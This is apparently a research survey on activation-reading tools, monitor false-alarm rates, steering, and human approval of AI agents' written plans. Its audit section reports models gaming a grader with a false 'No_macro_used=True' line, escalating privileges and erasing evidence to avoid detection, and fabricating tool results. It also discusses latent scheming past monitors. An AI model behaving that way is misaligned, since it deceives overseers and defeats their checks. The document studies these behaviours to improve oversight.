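The Jacobian lens is a simpler way to list the concepts at an intermediate layer. It takes Jacobians, matrices that record how small changes in an activation would affect later computation, and averages them over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary results, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

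### Describing an activation in words

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes it as a lightly retrained copy of the model, with a placeholder token in its prompt. Near the start of the oracle's computation, the software adds the activation *h* to the residual stream *r* at that token, scaled to the same length as *r*:

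```
r' = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖
```

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Some come from LatentQA, a dataset that uses activations from conversations in which the assistant follows an instruction. If the instruction was to talk about quantum mechanics, for example, the researchers know the answer to a question about what the assistant is doing.

The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried simple rewordings, their oracles' scores shifted by up to about 10%. They also asked an oracle about a response on electronic locks, and it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

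They designed natural language autoencoders to avoid the need for questions and known answers. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser (AV) receives an activation *h* and writes a short description *z*. The reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the error:

```
L   = E ‖ h − AR(z) ‖²
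FVE = 1 − L / E ‖ h − h̄ ‖²
```

FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation *h̄*, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The error measure does not require a description to be true or even readable, but the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from it keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

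Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". No one had to specify a rhyme or an animal in advance, which makes this kind of method attractive to an overseer who does not know what to look for. But the descriptions also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

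### Invented details

Autoencoder descriptions often contain false statements about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. These statements are usually close to the real subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could measure accuracy only for statements about the text. An overseer would mostly want to know what the model believes or intends, and statements about that cannot be checked against the text.

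In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for verifiably true statements and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 training steps. This made the checkable statements substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. It is unclear whether the improvement extends to statements that nobody can check.

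The researchers also let the verbaliser read 28 layers at once and a weighted mixture of earlier positions. To cover long transcripts with less compute, they averaged the activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. The best window size depended on what they were looking for. In one test, a broken tool led Qwen3 8B to make up a result. Phrases suggesting that the model recognised the invention, such as "mock license records", could appear anywhere in the invented passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. In another test, a secret word was easiest to detect at the start of the reply, and averaging hid it. The results for made-up content varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare designs with them.

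### What a description adds to the transcript

A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a reader will interpret the description correctly. If the verbaliser swapped "safe" and "dangerous" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead readers. Denamganaï proves a general version of this point, and so tests the readers directly.

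The test uses real conversations with a chatbot. Each has one true summary and several fluent false ones that change one or two claims, and a language model ranks the summaries using only the evidence it receives. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this evidence provides:

```
gain = (ranking score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)
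```

| Evidence | How it is produced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Converts an activation into its 30 most likely tokens | At most 7% |
| Activation oracle | Answers one general question about an activation | 19% |
| Natural language autoencoder | Describes an activation without a question | 12% for Qwen2.5 7B, about 25% for Gemma 3 12B |
| Transcript | The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |

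The transcript has a built-in advantage here because it determines which summary is true. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which cannot be determined from the transcript, and established the truth by running the model without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but most of it was lost when the other readers turned the activation into text, so monitors reading that text recovered little of it.

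Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Besides reading the transcript, it could use activation oracles, autoencoder descriptions or labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone. They changed some predictions, but the misleading changes offset the helpful ones. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

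Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3 8B identified a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3 8B was with either source. For these attributes, an overseer would do better to have a stronger model read the transcript.

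### Audits and production monitors

Developers have used activation readers to investigate individual incidents. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task that forbade macros (small stored programs). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations included reasoning about a grader and about using the added line to mislead it, although the model wrote none of this reasoning in its output. Bazzani and Mossing recount how an early version of the same model exploited a flaw to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. According to descriptions of its activations, the removal was an attempt to avoid detection.

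Such descriptions can suggest more planning than there was. In another audit, researchers had Opus 4.6 use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the reported answer, not at the tokens before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. A circuit supported this conclusion by showing that the model had already calculated 491 while reading the question and attended more strongly to that result than to the tool's.

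The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 quantifies this kind of evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect an internal state to a concrete choice or action. For the belief that the situation is a test, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this belief changes the model's behavior. A judge might also connect a belief to an action the model would have taken anyway.

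Anthropic now also uses these methods outside audits. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is doing this partly because written reasoning may become less informative, since Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Customers generally cannot see the activations of such models, so they have to rely on the developer to run such monitors.

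### False alarms at scale

A monitor with good accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when bad responses are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are bad. The monitor detects 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

```
true flags   = 0.95 × 100      = 95
false flags  = 0.01 × 999,900  = 9,999
correct share of flags = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%
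```

A reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged responses to find each bad one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Alternatively, a second monitor with the same error rates could check only the flagged responses. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones would remain.

It is hard to get two readers to make independent mistakes, because a response's subject may mislead both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens suggested that the model believed it was in a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fifty transcripts are too few to establish a rate, but a 4% rate would mean 40,000 false alarms in a million ordinary transcripts.

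Checking every token makes false alarms more likely. If a probe wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5% of harmless 500-token responses. The right reaction to a flag therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Asking a user to confirm a payment could be reasonable even when most alarms are false, but blocking the user's account would not be.

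### Steering as an edit

The closest equivalent to deleting an item from an old system's content plan is to edit the description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the descriptions from the carrot couplet and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference at the line break:

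```
Δ  = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)
h' = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖
```

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At 0.5 or above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The researchers say the steering succeeded only about half the time, compared with 70% for the feature injections in Haiku. Even at the higher strengths, fewer than 80% of lines ended in either new word, because some of the text broke down into phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

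The result also depended on the layer and the method. When the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstructed one instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku, where they used an autoencoder trained at the layer already known to hold the plan.

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single prompt token made odd answers much more common, and every answer was still a number. This suggests the edit changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended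 on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

An edit may also insert content without adjusting the text that leads up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered with planning features, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom the "a" or "an" that should precede it. Removing content is probably harder. If a model were writing a weather forecast from a table and an overseer steered it away from mentioning the wind, the wind speeds would still be in the table, and the model could look them up again at a later token. Deleting the wind speeds from the input would be simpler and more reliable. Where the unwanted content doesn't come from the input, an overseer could stop the response and request another. Anyone who steers the model has to read the finished text anyway to find out whether the edit worked.

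### From a planned word to a hidden aim

A researcher who predicts that a line will end in "rabbit" can check the prediction within a few tokens. A hidden aim, such as avoiding detection, may extend over hundreds of actions that each look harmless, and it need not correspond to any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors. Their experiments on grammatical articles and rhymes show how a model prepares for a word, which is only a small part of what such scheming would require.

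Researchers have found hidden aims mainly in models that other researchers trained to have them. One version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to exploit known flaws in the programs that score its responses, and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate it. Agents that could read autoencoder descriptions identified the aim without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. An autoencoder trained at a later layer revealed some of the model's specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim behind them. Karvonen and colleagues caution that success in detecting implanted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

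One approach starts from a complete action and works backwards to its cause. An AI investigator finds an unexpected behaviour, makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in one of 30.

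In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. The investigator thus traced a decision about the content of a whole text without reading any activations. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, so examining all 10,094 flags in the illustrative example would cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000.

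*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes combining such experiments with activation readings. Researchers change one factor, compare the complete texts that result, and look for the internal representations that carry the effect of the change. The paper tests this in only one setting, with one kind of change. It also finds that a method that reconstructs activations more accurately does not necessarily reconstruct behaviour more accurately, which is another reason to judge an activation reader by what the model goes on to do. These methods work best when the cause is in the prompt, where an investigator can remove it. If the cause is an aim the model acquired during training, the prompt may contain nothing to remove, and the investigator would first have to guess which situations bring the aim out.

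## Written plans approved before the text is produced

Because plans are hard to read reliably from activations, an overseer may prefer to have the model write its plan and wait for approval. The old data-to-text systems already allowed this, and software developers now do something similar with AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists joint planning as one of four kinds of oversight work, along with setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and checking the result. Developers use joint planning to settle what the task requires and to make their later checks easier.

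### The steps of a plan checkpoint

A plan checkpoint has five steps:

1. Propose: the model writes a plan from the request and the source material, but no text.
2. Review: a person or program compares the plan with the request, the sources and any rules that apply.
3. Edit or reject: the reviewer corrects the plan and approves it, or asks for a new one.
4. Realise: the model writes the text from the approved plan, or an agent carries out the task.
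5. Compare: a person or program checks the result against both the plan and the sources.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft agent of the same name that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent proposes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out. The user can edit the plan, ask for a new one or accept it. After each edit, the agent shows the user an updated plan, until the user accepts one. If the agent later finds that the plan isn't working, it writes a new one and needs approval again. A separate check stops it before irreversible actions, such as uploading a file, even if the user has approved the plan.

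The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) asks the operator for approval only once, before it uses an instrument. It shows a card that lists the samples it may use, the objective, the injection budget and the method, which a program has already checked against the instrument's rules. If the operator denies the request, the plan stays a draft and nothing is sent to the instrument. After an approval, the system checks each of the agent's submissions against the approved limits.

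The last step is easy for the laboratory agent, because a program can check whether a sample is on the approved list. It is much harder for prose, because a sentence can express every item in a plan and still mislead.

### What a reviewer can see at each stage

What a reviewer can judge depends on how far the plan has progressed through the stages of the old pipeline:

| Stage just finished | What a reviewer can now judge |
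|---|---|
| Content determination | Whether facts are missing, unsupported or unnecessary |
| Document structuring | Which facts come first, and which ones the text will present together |
| Aggregation | Which facts share a sentence and may therefore seem connected |
| Lexicalisation | Tone, hedging, and judgements such as "mild" for 15 °C |
| Referring expressions | Whether each name or pronoun points clearly to the right thing |
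| Surface realisation | The text as its readers will see it |

Most written plans stop after document structuring, so they show what the text will leave out and some of what it will emphasize, but very little of its tone or framing.

In the first, a hospital asks a model to write a discharge letter to a patient's family doctor. The hospital's record contains four important facts, and the model proposes a plan with three items:

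| In the record | In the plan |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) diagnosed on 4 March | Yes |
| Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, started at 5 mg a day | Yes |
| Discharged on 7 March | Yes |
| Family doctor to arrange a clotting test for 10 March | No |

Too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, so the doctor needs to know about the test. A reviewer who knows this can spot the gap more easily in a three-item plan than in a fluent letter, and can add the missing item before the model writes anything. A program could also find the gap by checking the plan against a list of required contents that includes "tests still due". But a reviewer with neither the record nor such a list might see nothing wrong, because nothing in the plan shows that an item is missing.

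In the second example, a model summarises a company's results for investors. The plan has four items, all correct:

1. Revenue rose 4% to $520 million.
2. Operating profit fell 30% to $35 million.
3. Net debt rose from $200 million to $300 million.
4. The company's lenders limit its net debt to $320 million.

The reviewer approves the plan, and the model writes: "Revenue grew a healthy 4% to $520 million. Operating profit eased 30% to $35 million, and net debt rose from $200 million to $300 million, comfortably within the lenders' $320 million limit." Every figure is right and in the planned order, so a program that compared the text with the plan would pass it. But the company added $100 million of debt in one year and can add only $20 million more. "Comfortably" hides how close the company is to its limit, which is the most important fact in the summary, and "eased" plays down the fall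 in profit.

Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have prevented this, because the plan contained neither word. The reviewer could have added the intended conclusion, "debt is close to the limit", as a fifth item, so that a later check could compare it with "comfortably". Otherwise, someone has to read the finished text.

### Plan formats

A plan's format determines how much of this checking a program can do. Each example below is a plan for the weekend forecast from the beginning of the report.

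| Format | Example | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed records | (Saturday, maximum, 10 °C) | Each field against the data | Wording |
| Entity chain | Saturday, 10 °C, Sunday, 15 °C | Whether each name, date or number is in the source | What the text says about each one |
| Questions and answers | "What will Saturday be like?" "Wet" | Whether the source gives that answer | Whether the source is right or the question is worth answering |
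| Source passages | A highlighted sentence from a forecaster's notes | Whether the passage is real | How the text interprets it |
| Free-text outline | "Start with the rain, then say that Sunday improves" | Very little without another language model | Facts and wording |

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser to write an entity chain before each summary. A program then deleted any entity that was not in the source article, and the model wrote its summary from the remaining chain. In tests on one-sentence news summaries, the share of entities in the model's summaries that came from the article rose from 75% to 94% for articles whose human-written summary used only names and numbers from the article, and from 36% to 75% for those where the human writer had drawn on outside knowledge or inference.

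Human graders saw less improvement in faithfulness. On a five-point scale, the average score went from 4.13 to 4.09 for the first group of articles and from 3.31 to 3.53 for the second. An example from an article about a footballer may show why. The model planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and wrote that Walsall had signed Liam Leahy on a two-year deal, but the player's name was Luke. The program removed "Liam" and "two", and the model then wrote that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", which was not in the chain. Removing "two" also lost a correct fact, since the human-written summary mentions a two-year contract.

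A question-and-answer plan fixes more of the content because it includes a claim about each entity. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) compared a summariser that had no plan with one that wrote all its questions and answers first, and with one that planned and wrote one sentence at a time. They also had the models write from plans with any questions the source could not answer removed. Scores are the percentage of summary sentences that a trained classifier judged to be supported by the source.

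| Source material | No plan | Whole plan first | Whole plan, filtered | Sentence by sentence | Sentence by sentence, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that answer a question | 82.5 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Web pages about a film, company or animal | 56.1 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| Transcripts of television episodes | 8.4 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 24.1 |

Planning helped, but the best model plans one sentence at a time, which is awkward for an overseer. A reviewer would have to approve a small plan before every sentence. The model that writes its whole plan first would let a reviewer approve the plan once, but on television transcripts it was hardly more accurate than a model with no plan.

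These plans are also longer, on average, than the summaries. In the training data for television episodes, the summaries averaged 127 words and their plans about 470. For the web questions, the summaries averaged 114 words and the plans about 160. A reviewer could read the finished summary in less time than its plan, though reviewing the plan would still allow a correction before the text is written.

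A person can catch errors that such a filter lets through. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface where users select which questions and answers to keep in the plan. In one example, the user asks why the sky is blue, and the first question-answer pair in the plan is wrong. A simple filter would probably have kept the pair, because it reads fluently and its answer appears in the source documents. The user leaves it out, and the error does not appear in the summary. Huot and colleagues did not measure how often people find such errors, and a user who doesn't already know why the sky is blue may not recognise a wrong answer.

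*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) adapts question plans for generating answers that cite their sources. One version of its model writes the questions itself. The other copies them from the input, which should make each question easier to trace.

Another approach is to use passages from the sources as the plan. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model select short passages, group them by planned sentence, and write each sentence from its group, which then served as the citation. In question answering, the cited material averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for a system that wrote text and citations together and cited whole documents.

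| Measure | Whole documents cited | Passages selected first |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check a summary | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time to check an answer | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summary sentences fully supported by their citations | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Answer sentences fully supported by their citations | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Checking was much faster, but the effect on support was mixed. Part of the drop for summaries comes from the stricter test, because a whole document is more likely than a short passage to contain a stray detail. About 42% of the unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often next to the selected passage. People saved time after the text was written, when they compared each sentence with its sources. Nobody reviewed the selected passages in advance, so the study does not show how long that would take or what it would catch.

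Free-text outlines are common for long reports, where a list of every fact would be unwieldy. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a research assistant that first writes a specification of the evidence it needs and what each section should cover. The system revises this specification in its early rounds, which takes less work than rewriting a full report. The paper recommends inspecting the specification early to check the planned requirements, but says that the facts must still be checked afterwards. The specification is written before the research, so it cannot show whether the evidence is true.

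### Whether reviewers recognise a flawed plan

The most informative user study is *Plan-Then-Execute*, by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025). They recruited 347 people online and, after exclusions, analysed data from 248. Participants worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into an action. Half the participants could edit the plan, and some in each half could correct the actions as the assistant carried them out, which made four groups.

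Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if it matched an expert's rating of the plan:

```
calibrated = 1  if the participant trusts a plan rated 5 out of 5
             1  if the participant distrusts a plan rated below 5
             0  otherwise
```

The first two numeric columns below give the rating of the assistant's original plan and the range of calibrated trust across the four groups. The last two show how often the final result was correct when participants could not correct the actions.

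| Task | Plan rating | Calibrated trust | Correct, plan not editable | Correct, plan editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–27% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 11–21% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 3–10% | 44% | 36% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 80–97% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 6% | 3% |

Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Allowing edits did not significantly improve calibrated trust on any task, and made it worse on the alarm task. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were persuasive because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

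The currency task is the clearest failure. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. It therefore always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. A reviewer who checked only the plan's content would have found nothing missing, because both transactions were there. To catch the problem, participants had to remember the one-action limit from the tutorial.

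The other figures are less negative than they seem, because the measure tests agreement with the expert's rating of the plan more than whether people could predict the outcome. The credit card plan was rated only 3, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it to work were usually right. The Japan plan had a perfect rating but nearly always failed, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. All three flawed plans were also for the higher-risk tasks, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of a flaw from that of the task.

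Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but their edits did not reliably help. The edits raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 but lowered the ratings of all three plans that had been perfect. On the alarm task, the edits significantly reduced the number of correct results. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. Correcting individual actions helped more consistently than correcting plans, most clearly on the Japan task, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

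Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and presumably write better plans, but better plans may not make review more effective. If most plans are good, an editor has more chances to make a good plan worse, and a reviewer who rarely finds mistakes may stop looking for them.

### Changing the plan as the work proceeds

*Cocoa* (2024) tests a system that lets users return to the plan after the assistant has started, which *Plan-Then-Execute* did not allow. Its agent searches for and summarises research papers inside a document editor, and users can edit a step, run it, look at the results and then change the rest of the plan. Sixteen researchers used both this system and an ordinary chat interface, for about 25 minutes each.

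Participants' plans had 86 completed steps in total. Participants edited 28 of them (33%) and reassigned 15 (17%) between themselves and the agent. They added 12 steps and deleted four. They rated the system as easier to steer than the chat interface (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but no more useful overall. They spent 34% of their time just reading its output, compared with 54% for the chat interface.

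These are the best available figures on how often users edit plans, and they suggest that users accept most steps as proposed. They do not measure how many accepted steps users had read carefully, or whether the edits made the results more accurate. Habits may change with experience. In the laboratory, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one for lack of time. When seven of them used the system for a week on their own projects, they kept more of the work for themselves, especially the writing and the strategic decisions.

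In a study of 12 people, *Magentic-UI* found that seven edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. A checkpoint is therefore useful even when the model makes no mistakes, because it lets users add preferences they had not stated. Three participants were disappointed that the agent did not carry out their changes.

Another experiment with the same agent replaced the human with a language model. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with help from this simulated user. Not all of the gain can be credited to plan review, because the simulated user had information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. It could also help during the task, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of cases.

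Real users did less well in the 12-person study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Participants could edit the plan, watch the browser and take control at any time, but 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion gave a wrong result. Ten of those errors came from one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. One participant noticed that the agent was not getting its prices from the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

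In two further studies with 12 people each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed how the agent presented its completed work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. The final design showed the requirements along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations).

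People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A plan also describes a process, so a sensible plan may make the result seem more trustworthy than it is. The studies also suggest that plans should include the agent's assumptions. In one aquarium attempt, the agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington state. If the plan had included that assumption, the user could have corrected it before the agent looked up any prices.

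### Plan approval in coding agents

Coding agents have made plan approval routine. In plan mode, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code proposes what it will do before it changes any files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users can comment on parts of the plan in some interfaces, or open the plan in a text editor. When they approve the plan, they also choose whether to review each edit by hand or let the agent continue with fewer interruptions. The handbook advises users not to approve a plan just because it is long or sounds confident, and warns that the automatic mode does not confine the agent to a protected environment. A user who reads the plan carefully but chooses the wrong approval option could therefore give the agent more freedom than intended.

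Some developers keep these plans after the work is done. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) cites plan files from public software projects, including one belonging to Adobe. The files are in folders created for the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Someone can later compare a saved plan with what the agent did.

Better tools for reviewing plans do not necessarily lead to more revision. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a purpose-built plan viewer with the ordinary plan mode of coding agents, and participants asked for 21 rounds of revision with each. They asked for changes to the plan's presentation less often with the new viewer (7 times versus 12), so the viewer may have made plans easier to read. Across both tools, 14 interventions led to a clarification but no change in the plan. A count of edits would miss these interventions, which may still have helped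 participants understand what they were approving.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of spreadsheet agents, measures more directly what a plan contributes. It records whether users first mention each requirement unprompted, in answer to the agent's question, after seeing a plan, or only after seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet. If many requirements first come up in response to the plan, having users review it gives the agent information it would otherwise have lacked. If they come up only after the changes, the plan came too early or was too abstract to be useful.

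In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible symptoms. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They could run tests because the agents had already done the work. A reviewer can't run a plan, so such defects would probably be even harder to find in one.

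An organisation that relies on plan approval also needs to know whether its reviewers are reading the plans. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" does not show whether the reviewer considered the plan before approving it. *Waypoint* logged when its plan viewer was open and in use, which would at least reveal approvals of plans that nobody had opened. An organisation could also test whether reviewers notice mistakes by occasionally inserting a known error, such as removing the clotting test from the plan for a discharge letter, and counting how many reviewers put it back.

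## Whether written plans are followed and are honest

Reviewing a plan is useful only if the text follows the plan (adherence) and the plan shows what determines the output (candour). If either condition fails, a reviewer can approve a sound plan and still get a bad text.

The investor summary from the previous section could fail in both ways. The model might leave out the lenders' limit even though the approved plan included it. Anyone who compared the plan with the summary could find this failure of adherence. If the prompt also contained a note in which the company's management asked for a reassuring tone, the model could list four correct facts in the plan, include them all in the summary, and choose the word "comfortably" because of the note. The plan would conceal the reason for the most misleading word in the summary, and comparing the two documents would not reveal it.

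### Realisers that see only the plan

Let *x* be the source material, *z* the plan and *y* the text. The strongest protection against unapproved content is to give the realiser the plan and withhold the source:

```
p(y | x, z) = p(y | z)
```

Puduppully and Lapata designed their system for writing sports reports so that once the plan is fixed, changing the source cannot change the text. An overseer can test any system for this property by changing a source fact that the plan leaves out, keeping the plan the same, and generating the text many times. If these texts differ systematically from those generated before the change, facts outside the approved plan are influencing them.

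The equation does not guarantee that the realiser follows the plan. The realiser can still skip a planned item, and if it is a large language model, it can add information from its training. Given a plan that mentions warfarin, it could add dietary advice found in neither the plan nor the hospital record. It could also write "comfortably" without seeing the company's accounts.

Withholding the source from the realiser causes problems. The sentence-tree realiser of Moryossef and colleagues received one sentence plan at a time, so it could not use "he" for a person it had already named. A realiser without the source also can't repair a bad plan. If the plan for the discharge letter omits the clotting test, a model needs the hospital record to restore it. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) describes similar problems in story generation, where early inconsistencies carry through to later stages and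 a rigid outline makes complex revisions harder.

Text can be just as good when its content is chosen first. Slobodkin and colleagues report that their system, which selects source passages before writing, matched or beat existing systems on the usual measures for its tasks. But the plan must be detailed enough for the realiser to work from, and a more detailed plan takes longer to review.

Most current systems put the request, the source and the plan in the same prompt, so the model can draw on all three. PlanGen's realiser also received the whole input, and its developers had to add a reward for following the plan. Without such a reward or other enforcement, the only way to know how closely a model follows its plans is to measure it.

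### How closely models follow their plans

Books are a demanding test, because the plan may be tens of thousands of words behind the passage the model is writing. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) used models to summarise each of about 6,000 public-domain books by scene, by chapter and as a whole. They then trained another model to turn a prompt into increasingly detailed plans and finally into the original text. When this model wrote its own books, the first chapter scored 73.1% for following its plan and the last chapter evaluated scored 50.8%. A reviewer who approved the whole plan at the start would therefore have had much less control over the later chapters.

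A high score for following an outline does not mean that the text is good, because a section that just restates the outline could score well while telling the reader little new. In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write articles section by section from summaries of four or five sentences, and used a language model to grade how well each section followed its summary. They observed that models often just restated the outline's main points when they should have been explaining experimental results.

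*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to use a plan. In one, the agent wrote a plan and received it as part of its prompt, then worked in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. In the other, a separate program controlled the work according to the type of plan. For a fixed plan, for example, the program went through the steps in order and did not let the agent replan.

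A rule-based checker counted a plan as preserved only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order. The agent could take extra actions between steps. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models tested.

| Benchmark | Plans preserved when only in the prompt | Tasks solved, plan only in the prompt | Tasks solved, fixed plan enforced | Tasks solved, best enforced type of plan |
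|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27% | 48% | 56% | 92% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 45% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25% | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 68% | 47% | 37% | 58% |

On the first three benchmarks, the three models preserved between 12% and 45% of their plans. They preserved longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek preserved 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 31% of those with six or seven, and 6% of those with more than ten.

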